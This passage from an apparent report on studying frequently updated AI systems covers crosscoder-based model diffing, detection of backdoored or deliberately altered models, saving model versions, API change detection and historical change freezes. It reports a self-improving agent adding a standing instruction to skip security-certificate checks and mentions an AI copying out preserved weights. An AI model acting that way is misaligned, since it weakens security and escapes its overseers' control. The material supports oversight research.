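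Fine-tuning rotates the directions of features, which is one source of false alarms. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish a feature that has moved from one that is new. They advise treating every feature that appears exclusive to one model as a hypothesis that needs a further test.

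### Small changes and chance

Most updates change a model far less than replacing Llama with Qwen would, and ordinary crosscoders are weak at finding small changes. A feature that matters only in a few situations barely reduces the reconstruction error, so training spends the dictionary on what the models share. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* describes one way around this, which is to subtract first and train the dictionary on the difference alone. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, keep both models in view and add a term to the loss:

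*L*₍Δ₎ = ‖(*x*ᴮ − *x*ᴬ) − Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (*v*ᵢᴮ − *v*ᵢᴬ)‖²

The sum covers only features outside the shared part of the dictionary, so these features have to account for the difference between the models. To make that difference larger, Kassem and colleagues had the old model answer half of 200,000 prompts and the new model answer the other half, then ran the resulting texts through both models.

They tested this on ten deliberately altered models of the same four kinds that Minder and colleagues used. For each model, they took the three features most skewed toward the altered version and checked whether steering with them strengthened or suppressed the trained behavior. They found at least one feature that did so in each of the ten models. With the version that had reserved shared features, they found one in six models, and with crosscoders that had neither addition, in at most five. An AI grader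 that saw only the features and the steered answers did about as well as the questioning investigator on false facts and bad advice, but worse on the model trained to express a love of cats.

A method built to find small differences might find them where there are none, so Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama. All relative lengths fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature stood out. That rules out one kind of error, but identical copies are an easy test. Repeating the same training with a different random starting point produces a slightly different model, and a diff also picks up these chance differences.

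Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, mapped the 10,000 strongest links between features that are active together in Qwen3-1.7B, then compared maps by the share of links that appeared in only one of the two. Fine-tuning on examples changed the map by about 6%. Maps from two runs of the same fine-tuning differed by 3.4% to 3.8%, more than half as much. A light round of reinforcement learning made the model more accurate at its task, but its map differed from the original no more than the retrained models' maps differed from one another. Rebuilding a map on a different type of graphics chip changed it about as much as rerunning the fine-tuning did.

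It takes many reruns to rule out chance. If an update had no more effect than a rerun, the original and each of the *k* reruns would be equally likely to be the odd one out, so the probability of a false alarm cannot be lower than 1/(*k* + 1). With four reruns, that limit is one in five. To reach the customary one in twenty, a developer would have to repeat the training 19 times, which is impractical for a model that changes every five hours.

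Customers use the model from only one training run, so a difference that arose by chance in that run is still a real difference between the old version and the new. Reruns matter more to a team studying what its training method does than to one studying how the current version behaves. The result for reinforcement learning is more troubling for both teams. Cursor's updates use reinforcement learning, and comparing neighboring checkpoints might show nothing unusual even when the model has learned something new.

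### Errors that add up

A list of changes is of limited use to people who do not understand the system being changed. If the tax office's model misread a field on a form last year and still does, comparing last year's version with the current one will not reveal the error. Any mistakes or gaps in a team's first study of the system will remain until someone studies it afresh.

Each comparison can also miss something. Suppose a share *s* of findings survives each update, a comparison catches a share *q* of those that fail, and the team corrects everything it catches before the next update. The share of its findings that remains correct after each update is then

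*s*′ = 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*).

If 99% of findings survive and the comparison catches 90% of the rest, *s*′ is 99.9%. With updates every five hours, the remaining errors accumulate as follows:

| Failed findings that each comparison catches | Correct after 30 days | Correct after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0% |
| 90% | 87% | 17% |
| 99% | 99% | 84% |

Comparing versions helps a great deal for a month, but after a year even a very good method leaves a team wrong about a sixth of what it believes. The team is unlikely to suspect these errors, because it has checked every update. The calculation assumes that every failed finding is equally easy to catch. If the method always misses the same kind of change, the errors will build up in whatever that kind of change affects, which may be the part of the system that matters most.

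A chain of comparisons is likely to miss slow drift. For example, Composer's shift from editing code to asking questions may have been too small to notice from one checkpoint to the next.

A team can limit the errors by occasionally comparing the current version directly with the one it originally studied, if it kept a copy. In the example above, 76% of the original findings are out of date after 30 days. A direct comparison that catches 90% of these leaves about 8% of the team's findings wrong, compared with 13% after a chain of 144 comparisons. But the team then has to redo more than two thirds of its findings, which is almost as much work as starting over, and a large difference is probably harder to interpret than a small one.

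Another option is to train one crosscoder on many versions, with a separate set of vectors for each. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) proposes this for tracking features across snapshots from a model's pre-training, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) proposes it for a model that learns one task after another. The crosscoder then describes every version with the same features, so errors can't build up through a chain of translations. However, someone has to train the crosscoder further before it has vectors for a new version. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders on three snapshots at once and then on pairs of them to check that the results are consistent. A team could use the same check to estimate how much its chain of comparisons has missed.

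*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) matches features across seven checkpoints of two small models and finds that most of the appearances, disappearances and other changes happen in the first 7% of training. This may make updates to a finished model easier to study, since they come long after that period, but nobody has shown that features are as stable during fine-tuning.

### How the changes work together

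Even a complete and correct list of differences can leave a team unable to predict what the new version will do, because the effect of one change may depend on another. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this using hybrid models. A language model processes text in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Zhou combined the early layers of either a base model or its instruction-trained successor with the late layers of either, and measured how strongly each combination favored the successor's choice of word over the base model's.

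On average over five pairs of models, replacing the old late layers with the new ones raised the score of the successor's word by 0.76 points with the old early layers and by 2.44 points with the new ones, so about two thirds of the late change's effect depended on the early change. In a model trained on mathematics, however, the new late layers added about 3.4 points with the old early layers and 3.3 with the new ones, so their effect didn't depend on the early change. A reviewer who knows only that the late layers changed can't tell whether their effect depends on changes in the early layers.

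The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the list of differences. Fifty differences make 1,225 pairs, plus larger combinations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measures how much interactions matter in a small model that writes children's stories. At a typical neuron, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of the total contribution from all features. When the researchers kept only each neuron's strongest feature in one layer, an ordinary crosscoder retained about 10% of the layer's contribution to performance, compared with about 60% for a crosscoder with an extra penalty on interactions. Such a penalty makes a list of features more informative, but a strong one also makes the crosscoder less accurate.

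Reviewers of ordinary code face the same problem. Suppose a programmer removes a check for duplicate payments because the ordering system never sends a request twice. A month later, someone on another team changes the ordering system to resend any request that gets no answer within ten seconds. Each diff looks harmless to its reviewer, but together the changes can cause duplicate payments to a supplier. The memory bug in Claude Code was this kind of problem.

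Unlike model diffs, code diffs are exact. A reviewer can be certain that no line outside the diff has changed, while a crosscoder's list of differences between models may be incomplete or partly wrong. But a code diff does not show why someone made a change, and it covers only the code, which is one layer of an AI-run system.

### Letting AI do the comparing

In the example with 1,000 findings, a comparison that catches 90% of the failures flags nine findings every five hours, or about 43 a day. People would have trouble just keeping up with the corrections. AI investigators can raise the study rate, because they work around the clock and many can run at once.

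The tools are also becoming easier to reuse. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a program that puts a difference in activity into words. After training on the original model, the program could be applied to lightly fine-tuned successors, and its accuracy dropped noticeably only with the largest model. It named the secret word in most of the models that had one, but was worse than Minder and colleagues' method at recognizing models trained on bad advice. For teams that rent a model and can't see inside it, Barez and colleagues describe a method in which a language model compares two versions' answers to many prompts, then groups and describes the differences.

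A team has regained understanding this way only if its members can tell a good report from a bad one. In the experiments, a grader could check the investigator's conclusion because someone had planted the change and recorded it. With a real update, nobody knows the answer in advance. Staff can still repeat the steering tests themselves. They can also slip in a version they have changed themselves, or two identical copies, and see what the investigator reports.

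## Keeping fixed versions to study

Tests like these, and any other comparison between versions, are possible only if someone has kept the earlier version. People can study a saved copy instead of halting the live system only if the copy contains what they want to understand.

### What a copy must contain

Suppose the office agent that pays invoices approved a strange payment in March, and in June the finance department wants to know why. To reconstruct the decision, the department needs:

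- The model's weights or, if another company runs the model, access to the same dated version.
- The surrounding code, including the software and type of chip that ran the model.
- The prompts and tools, along with what each tool returned at the time. A supplier database searched in June gives June's answers.
- The agent's memory as it stood just before the payment.
- The random settings that governed the model's choice of words.
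- The inputs and logs: the invoice, the agent's intermediate steps and any human approval.

Even with the random settings, a rerun may come out differently. A language model gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ and picks it with probability

*P*(*i*) = *e*^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ *e*^(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where the temperature *T* controls how often it picks something other than the favorite. Saving the temperature and the starting point of the random number generator should reproduce the same words. In practice the scores themselves vary between identical requests, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain. (An LLM is a large language model, and an API is the programming interface through which other software reaches it.) A server processes each request together with other customers' requests, which slightly alters the arithmetic, and it may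 send the next request to a different chip. A single rerun that differs from the log is therefore no proof that the copy is faulty. The department has to rerun the invoice many times and see how often the agent approves it.

To understand a system that rewrites itself, people need saved copies of more than one version. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment in which one agent repeatedly improved another. Some of the practice tasks involved websites whose security certificates no outside authority had vouched for, so the improving agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. Someone who had only the latest version could find the instruction but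 not the reason for it. Saved versions would show when the instruction was added, and the saved practice tasks would show why.

### Replaying old inputs

The main use of a saved version is replay. A team runs a sample of recorded inputs through the old version several times to confirm that the results match the logs, then runs the same inputs through the new version and examines the differences.

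Replay works best when the input doesn't depend on what the system does. A tax return is the same whichever model reads it. A conversation is harder to replay, because if the new version asks a question where the old one edited a file, the customer's recorded reply no longer makes sense. The team can replay each turn separately, supplying the recorded conversation up to that point. That tests single steps, but not how the new version's choices affect later turns. Another option is to have an AI model play the customer, but then the team has to keep that model fixed too.

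People who repair systems also need exact records. Park, Barreto and colleagues (*Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, 2026) built a tool in which AI agents help people look for faults in shopping assistants, and interviewed four practitioners about the results. The practitioners wanted to repeat successful attacks after a fix, which requires the full sequence of messages, not just a summary. They also thought somebody has to maintain and evaluate the auditing agents themselves. In a trial with 71 auditors, help from the agents raised the average success rate of attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%. A company that adopted such a tool between two audits could wrongly conclude that its assistant had become three times easier to attack, when only the audit had changed.

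The same confusion can arise inside a system that revises its own tests. Pu and colleagues warn that higher scores may then reflect a change in what the system measures. One remedy is to freeze both versions and score each with both tests. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70 | 82 |
| New version | 68 | 85 |

The system would report a gain of 15 points, from the old version's 70 on the old test to the new version's 85 on the new test. But the old version scores 82 on the new test, and the new version scores slightly below 70 on the old test. People still have to decide which test measures what they care about, preferably with the help of a third test that the system can't alter.

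Pu and colleagues also propose restarting saved versions. Two copies start from the same version and continue improving with equal budgets, one using the old improvement method and the other the revised one. If the second does better, the revised method is probably the reason. The team can do this only if it has saved everything the system needs to keep changing, including its training program.

### What developers keep

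Many providers let customers choose a dated version of a model, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which is supposed to stay the same. But providers eventually retire these versions. Anthropic retired about eight Claude models over a recent twelve months.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models that see significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists, even after retiring them. It does so partly because researchers still have a lot to learn from old models, especially by comparing them with newer ones. It will also write a report on each retired model and record an interview with it. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi says he thinks this is more than any other laboratory has done, but that the company still has to find practical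 ways to give people access to old models.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of its chat service can still use the model, and developers can apply for API access. The company makes no such promise for other models. This access lets people question the model and record its answers, but not examine its weights or internal activity.

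The promise covers only weights, the first item on the finance department's list. Saved weights alone would not have been enough to reconstruct the faults in Claude Code, for example. When developers publish a model's weights, outsiders can keep copies and study the internals without permission, but they still lack the prompts, memory and logs of any service built on the model.

### Detecting changes nobody announced

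People outside a company may not know that the version they studied has been replaced. In 2023 many users suspected that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had become worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared its March and June snapshots in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). In the final version of their study, they asked each snapshot whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, because the June snapshot no longer wrote out its reasoning when told to.

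An earlier version of the study used only prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model can get every such question right by always answering "prime". They tried 500 numbers that were not prime and concluded that both snapshots were guessing. The March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime" and the June one nearly always guessed "not prime". They thought GPT-4's behavior had changed but saw no evidence that its capability had declined.

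The figures in the final study support them only partly. The June snapshot labeled about 99% of the numbers not prime. But the March snapshot correctly labeled about 70% of the non-primes, which is hard to explain if it nearly always answered "prime". The disagreement probably comes from the choice of numbers. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all non-primes in a range, many of which have small, easily found factors, while Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30. They could run this check only because OpenAI still offered both snapshots, which at the time it kept for just a few months.

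A change in a system's behavior matters to people trying to understand it, even if the underlying capability is intact. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, in large part because the June snapshot added text around the code. The code may have been as good as before, but software that ran the output directly would have failed. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought the missing release notes might be the bigger story.

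Comparing two labeled snapshots can't reveal a change within a single version. Later methods watch for that by sending the same requests again and again. The method in *You've Changed* (2025) detects changes from ordinary generated text, though it can't tell what caused them. Chauvin and Le Merrer's group made such monitoring much cheaper by using the scores that some providers return for the likeliest tokens. Every hour their program sent the letter "x" and requested one token in reply. It averaged each token's score over 24 requests and compared the result with the previous 24:

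*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two averages for token *i*, and *n* is the number of tokens. They counted a suspected change when *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each one company's service for one model) for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them involving models with published weights. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer and two declined to give details. They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but their strict threshold could have missed small ones. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 or more for the older methods they tested. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects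 customers to many providers, returned the scores this monitoring needs.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that needs only the model's ordinary output. It uses requests for which two tokens are tied for the highest score. At a temperature of 0.001, the model picks a token that leads by a full point almost every time, both before and after a small update. It picks each of two tied tokens half the time, but if an update raises the score of one by just 0.01, that token becomes *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other.

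To find such requests, the researchers sent short random inputs three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They then repeated up to five of these on each endpoint every day, again three times each. An unchanged tie gives the same answer three times in a row about a quarter of the time, but five ties would all do so only about once in a thousand. The researchers also counted a shift as a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

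With these methods, a team can tell when its findings may be out of date and which of its logs belong to which version, but not what changed. An outsider who learns from an alarm that the old version is gone can study it only through whatever outputs they already saved.

### What no copy contains

A copy of a feed algorithm can show which posts it would rank first, but not how months of reading them would affect anyone's opinions. To find that out, researchers need to study people who use the live system.

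Meta allowed outside academics to run such experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. It could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. In an experiment led by Andrew Guess of Princeton, a randomly chosen group saw posts newest first from September 24 to December 23, while a comparison group kept the algorithmic feed. The first group spent less time on the platforms, but its political attitudes did not change substantially. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports another experiment, in which removing political ads for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on users' knowledge, polarization or turnout.

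The feed experiment had a flaw that a saved copy might have helped to measure. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the experiment to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, so the comparison group did not see Facebook's normal feed. Guess and his coauthors had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% while the changes could have had an effect.

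If the changes lowered the share of untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% and left the chronological feed alone, the share under the normal algorithm would have been about 22% below the chronological feed's, instead of 41%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and their study periods only partly overlap. It also concerns what people saw, not what they came to believe.

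Guess and his coauthors had acknowledged that their results might have differed if another ranking system had replaced the chronological feed. That caveat doesn't cover a change in the feed they used for comparison. In September 2024, *Science*, which had published the paper, ran an editorial about the problem, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media*. Holden Thorp, the journal's editor in chief, said that readers of the paper needed to know about the concerns, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The journal published a correction to the paper that December. The dispute has continued in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, which criticizes the original publications for not explicitly mentioning the emergency changes and questions the reliability of their data.

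If Meta had saved the September algorithm and the posts available to each user, researchers could have run November's posts through it and compared the resulting feeds. That would have given a much better estimate of how the emergency changes affected people's feeds. But users might have shared different posts under the old algorithm, and a replay would not include those posts. Researchers can't repeat the experiment now, either. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, calls the study "already historical" because both platforms have changed so much since 2020.

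The finding about attitudes also has several possible explanations. In *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a statement published by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the project's leaders said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. The experiment may have been too short, or the platforms may have been around for too long. The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues supports the second possibility. If Facebook's algorithm had also led people to accounts they kept following, three months without it would not have undone that effect.

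Live experiments don't always need the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 participants in real time for ten days (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). They controlled their own reordering, but X could still have changed the underlying algorithm. Experiments on individuals also miss effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes, because each participant still sees posts by people who use the ordinary feed.

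Other programs can be as important as other people. Researchers could not have learned how high-frequency traders would react to the mutual fund's selling program in the Flash Crash of 2010 by studying a copy of that program alone. They can run copies of several agents together, but only if they have the right ones, and many belong to other companies. A copy also lacks the memory that an agent builds up later. The office agent's copy from March doesn't have the procedures it would have built up by June, which depend on invoices that had not yet arrived.

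### The cost of keeping copies

Storing weights is cheap. If a model has a trillion two-byte weights and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, one copy costs $40 a month. A company that produced checkpoints at Cursor's fastest pace and saved them all would have about 1,750 copies after a year and a monthly bill of about $70,000.

Keeping old versions ready for use costs far more than storing them. If the same model needs 32 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, keeping one version running constantly costs about $47,000 a month, over a thousand times as much as storing it. Anthropic gives a similar reason for retiring models, which is that the cost of serving them grows roughly in line with their number. Starting an old version only when someone wants to study it is much cheaper, at about $1,500 for each day it runs in this example. However, a commenter on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight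 Preservation* notes that reinstalling all the software an old model depends on can add to the cost.

Keeping old weights is also a security risk. *On model weight preservation* argues that if a model is so dangerous that its developer has to shut it down quickly, keeping its weights could be reckless, because outsiders might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. The version investigators would most want to study may therefore be the least safe to keep.

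The logs raise a different problem because they contain customers' code, letters and finances. Pu and colleagues note that stored interactions can expose private information, which later versions of a system may inherit. A company can delete names and account numbers, but if the invoice agent approved the payment because of a particular supplier's name, replaying the log without that name will not reproduce the decision.

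The biggest drawback of studying a saved version may be how much of researchers' time it takes. If the live system is updated every five hours and each finding has a 99% chance of still applying after each update, a team that studies a saved version for a month does about four times as much work per finding that still applies as it would if the system never changed. If the chance is 99.9%, the team does only about 15% more work.

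### When a copy can replace a freeze

| Question | Is a frozen copy enough? |
|---|---|
| Why did the system approve this payment in March? | Yes, if the copy includes the memory, prompts, tool results and logs |
| Did the update cause these complaints? | Usually, if the team can replay the same inputs on both versions |
| How will several agents behave together? | Partly, if the team has copies of all of them |
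| How does the system change its users over several months? | No, this requires live users |
| Is the version now running safe enough to leave on? | Only as far as findings about the copy still hold |

For the first two questions, a good copy is better than a freeze because the team can repeat an experiment as often as it likes and nobody has to wait for improvements. A freeze alone would not answer the fourth question either, since that also requires a comparison group. Researchers could create one by keeping a randomly chosen share of users on the old version while everyone else moves to the new one. Both versions would then have live users, but the two groups would still influence each other.

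A saved copy substitutes least well for the live system on the last question. Suppose the tax office spends three months working out, on a saved version, how to redirect its system from small errors to large frauds. It can test the redesign thoroughly on that version. But if the live system has changed a great deal by then, the office must either return to the saved version and lose three months of improvements, or repeat much of the work on the new one.

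## Stopping changes to the live system

If the live system did not change while staff studied the copy, the tax office would not lose three months of improvements or have to repeat its work. The office could impose a change freeze, during which the system keeps choosing returns to audit but nobody alters it. It could also shut the system down, and officials would then choose returns some other way or not at all. A shutdown does not necessarily include a freeze, because engineers can rebuild a system while nobody is using it.

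Organizations have sometimes stopped work or changes so that they could understand a system better. None of the four cases below was a complete freeze of a running system.

| Case | Did the system keep running? | Which changes stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| Millstone nuclear plant, from 1996 | No | None, since repairs continued |
| Microsoft Windows, 2002 | Yes, in the versions customers already had | New code for the next version |
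| Medicare, 1998 to 2000 | Yes | Some changes required by law |
| Amazon's retail systems, 2026 | Yes | None outright, but each needed more checks |

### What Millstone's owner had lost

A subsidiary of the electricity company Northeast Utilities operated three reactors at the Millstone plant in Waterford, Connecticut. A US nuclear plant has a design basis, a record of what each system must be able to do and within what limits. Engineers need it, and the calculations behind it, to judge whether a change is safe. At Millstone, the records no longer matched the plant.

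The *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, gives dozens of examples. In 1978 and 1988 the company modified the pool that holds used fuel at Unit 1. The design called for half-inch holes in a pipe to let in air, which would stop water from siphoning out of the pool. The company left the holes out of the work instructions, and the cooling system ran without them until staff noticed in August 1995. In other cases engineers changed the plant without properly assessing the consequences, or did not update the safety report afterwards.

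The company's own auditors generally found the weaknesses at Millstone, but managers responded slowly or incompletely. Internal reports since 1991 had described distrust between staff and management, and the company had punished some employees who raised concerns, including concerns about the design. The NRC proposed fines of $2.1 million, although the violations had not harmed the public.

The company had already shut the reactors down for other reasons when the shutdown became a period of study. According to Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, a paper by the NRC's executive director for operations, Unit 1 stopped in November 1995 for routine refueling. The company shut Unit 2 in February 1996 because debris could have clogged valves in an emergency cooling system, and Unit 3 in March because some of the valves that isolate the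 reactor building did not meet requirements. In June the NRC decided that no unit could restart without a vote of its commissioners, and in August it ordered an independent check of the company's work on the design.

### How people rebuilt the knowledge

Callan (1998), in *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3*, describes how this worked at the newest reactor:

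1. The company re-established the design basis of 88 important systems and corrected the faults it found.
2. An engineering firm, Sargent & Lundy, rechecked 15 of those systems in detail, along with their connections to 51 others.
3. The firm checked the critical features of the 22 systems needed to control an accident.
4. It examined 11 procedures through which staff could alter the plant outside the main design process, and about 300 changes that staff had made that way over the plant's life.
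5. NRC inspectors spent about 12,000 hours checking all this, partly by examining systems themselves.

Sargent & Lundy's share alone took about 160,000 hours, or roughly 80 years of full-time work for one person. By May 21, 1998, the firm had found 18 departures from the design basis, none of which would have stopped a system from doing its job, and 580 smaller errors. Callan took this as evidence that the company's own review had worked, but accepted that similar faults probably remained in systems the firm had not rechecked. If all 18 departures came from the 15 systems the firm studied in detail, the same rate would mean about 88 more in the other 73 systems. The true number is probably lower, because the firm also reviewed parts of other systems. People regained enough understanding to decide whether the reactor could run safely, but they did not know everything that was wrong with it.

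The recovery involved more than documents. Marty Bowling, on loan from another utility to lead the work on Millstone's Unit 2, told Nuclear Engineering International that the root cause was ineffective leadership. The NRC also made the company show that employees could report safety problems without fear of retaliation, which allowed managers to learn what the staff already knew.

### The bill

Unit 3 received permission to restart in June 1998, after 27 months shut down. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Unit 2 restarted in May 1999, more than three years after it stopped, and that the company retired Unit 1 in 1998 because of cost. Getting the plant and its records to match again took 300 people at each of Units 2 and 3 two years and cost more than $500 million.

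The company also had to replace the electricity that the reactors would have produced. Northeast Utilities put the cost at about $260 million in 1996 and $340 million in 1997, or almost $1 million a day. Replacement power, operation and maintenance for Millstone together cost nearly $900 million in 1997, according to Northeast Utilities' *Management's Discussion and Analysis* for 1998. Some of that was ordinary maintenance, which the company would have paid for anyway.

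Other people bore some of the burden. The three reactors represented 38% of the generating capacity available in Connecticut. The Connecticut Siting Council's *Review of the Connecticut Electric Utilities' 1997 Twenty-Year Forecasts* (1997) reports that the utilities installed 200 megawatts of emergency turbines, restarted retired power stations and placed eight mobile generators at a Navy base. The council expected the old stations to worsen air pollution and warned of possible rolling blackouts in hot weather. A cool summer in 1996 had helped the state avoid a shortage.

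### Plants that kept running

Other utilities had already begun to rebuild their design records without long shutdowns. *An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs* (Imbro, 1991) describes a 1989 NRC survey of six of them. They had the same problem as Millstone. For example, an inspection at the Turkey Point plant in Florida had found that a backup gas supply for some emergency valves lasted six or seven minutes, while the operators' training and procedures assumed 15 to 20.

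The utilities searched archives, warehouses and engineers' personal files, sometimes screening over a million documents for one plant. They then wrote a summary of each important system, covering its purpose, its limits and the calculations that supported them. If nobody could find a calculation, the utility could redo it or use test results to show that the equipment worked. A reactor supplier advised utilities to hurry while the engineers who remembered the original design were still available.

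The searches raised safety questions faster than engineers could answer them, and on several occasions a plant shut down until it had an answer. Some utilities responded by estimating how much each open question added to the risk of an accident, and started with those that added the most. They stopped a reactor because of a particular doubt, and continued the rest of the study while the plants ran.

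One utility estimated that each summary would take 1,500 staff hours and cost about $300,000, including checks in the plant. For 88 systems, that would be 132,000 hours and $26 million, about a tenth of what Millstone spent per reactor, not counting replacement power. This comparison overstates how much cheaper the work was at the operating plants, because their prices were from years earlier and most of the six utilities did not review whether the supporting calculations were technically sound. One of the six had outside contractors write high-quality summaries, but its own engineers hardly used them because they had not helped write them and did not know what they contained.

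Later inspections suggest that most plants could safely stay open while people checked their records. After Millstone, the NRC asked every US plant about its design information and carried out about 70 inspections between January 1997 and August 1999. Travers (2000), in *Completion of Staff Followup Activities Related to Adequacy and Availability*, concludes that the systems inspected could generally do their job, although many plants departed from their design in some way. The most serious exception was D.C. Cook in Michigan, where inspectors found a systemic failure to control the design.

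The NRC did not choose at random which plants stayed open, so those plants were probably in better condition than Millstone. Even so, they show that engineers can recover the design of a reactor while it runs. Millstone had to stay shut because, until the review was finished, nobody could assure the regulator that its safety systems would work. That is a reason not to use a poorly understood system, even if shutting it down makes it no easier to study.

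### Microsoft stops writing Windows

In early 2002 Microsoft's engineers could build and extend Windows, but they did not know well enough how an attacker might break into it. Parts of the code were old, and two computer worms had spread through Microsoft's software the year before. The company decided to stop development and look for security flaws.

Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, described the halt to Stevenson of CODE Magazine. In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 Windows staff in writing secure code. From February 1 everyone stopped other work. They began with threat models, which set out how an attacker could reach a component and what damage might follow. They used these models to decide which code to examine first, and used a database to make sure that a named developer signed off on every file in Windows. By the end of March they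 had made some design changes and begun fixing faults. They finished the repairs during normal development.

Microsoft (2003) says the halt involved more than 11,000 engineers and lasted ten weeks, while Lipner gives 8,500 people and two months. Training and preparation may explain part of the difference in time. According to *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002), Bill Gates, then the company's chairman, told customers that the security effort had cost over $100 million in six months, mostly because of the break in writing code. Even if the halt accounted for the whole amount, that is only about $47,000 to $71,000 per year of an engineer's work, depending on which figures are right. This looks low for Microsoft, and it leaves out whatever the company lost by releasing products later.

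Engineers found half of the bugs through threat models. They also turned off or restricted more than 20 services that had previously run by default. Such changes protect customers even from faults that nobody has found. Some faults did remain. In July 2003, three months after the new version went on sale as Windows Server 2003, Microsoft patched a serious fault that affected both it and older versions. The Blaster worm used that fault to spread the next month.

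The halt applied to unreleased code. Directions on Microsoft (2002) reported that Microsoft had stopped new development on the next scheduled version of Windows, so customers kept using the version they had. Teams working on other products, including Office and the database program SQL Server, later halted for one to two months each, at staggered times between March and July. Microsoft then made security checks part of ordinary development. *Inside the Windows Security Push* (Lipner and Howard, 2023) traces that lasting process back to the halt. If engineers could later do much of the same work alongside development, that work did not strictly require a halt, but the halt gave thousands of people time to learn a skill that few of them had.

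### Medicare postpones the law

Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people, came closest to a true change freeze. In the late 1990s, many of its computer programs stored years as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Dozens of private contractors processed its claims, and the agency in charge, then called the Health Care Financing Administration, had to find every place their software used dates, then correct and test the software.

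Congress had meanwhile ordered changes to the same software. A 1997 law required a new way of paying hospitals for outpatient care from January 1999. The agency postponed it, and the new method began 19 months late, in August 2000. Claims processing and the date repairs continued throughout, and Medicare entered 2000 without serious disruption.

The two kinds of work competed for the same programmers and interfered with each other. A contractor that tested a repaired program and then rewrote part of it for the new payment method would have to test the program again. Because the January 1, 2000 deadline was fixed, the agency had stronger grounds than Microsoft for saying it had to stop other changes. But it never tried doing both at full speed, so its success does not prove that the delay was necessary.

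The delay also cost patients money. Under the old rules they owed 20% of what the hospital charged for outpatient care, which was often far more than 20% of what the hospital finally received. The new method was supposed to lower their share gradually, and the delay postponed that reduction.

### Amazon's 90 days

The most recent case involves AI directly, although Amazon disputes how much. In early March 2026 its online store had several serious failures. One on March 2 showed wrong delivery times at checkout and led to about 120,000 lost orders, and another on March 5 led to 6.3 million, according to internal documents that NDTV describes, citing Business Insider. Amazon then introduced what Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, called "controlled friction" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payment. For 90 days, engineers had to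 get two people to review each change, document it in an internal approval tool, and pass automated checks.

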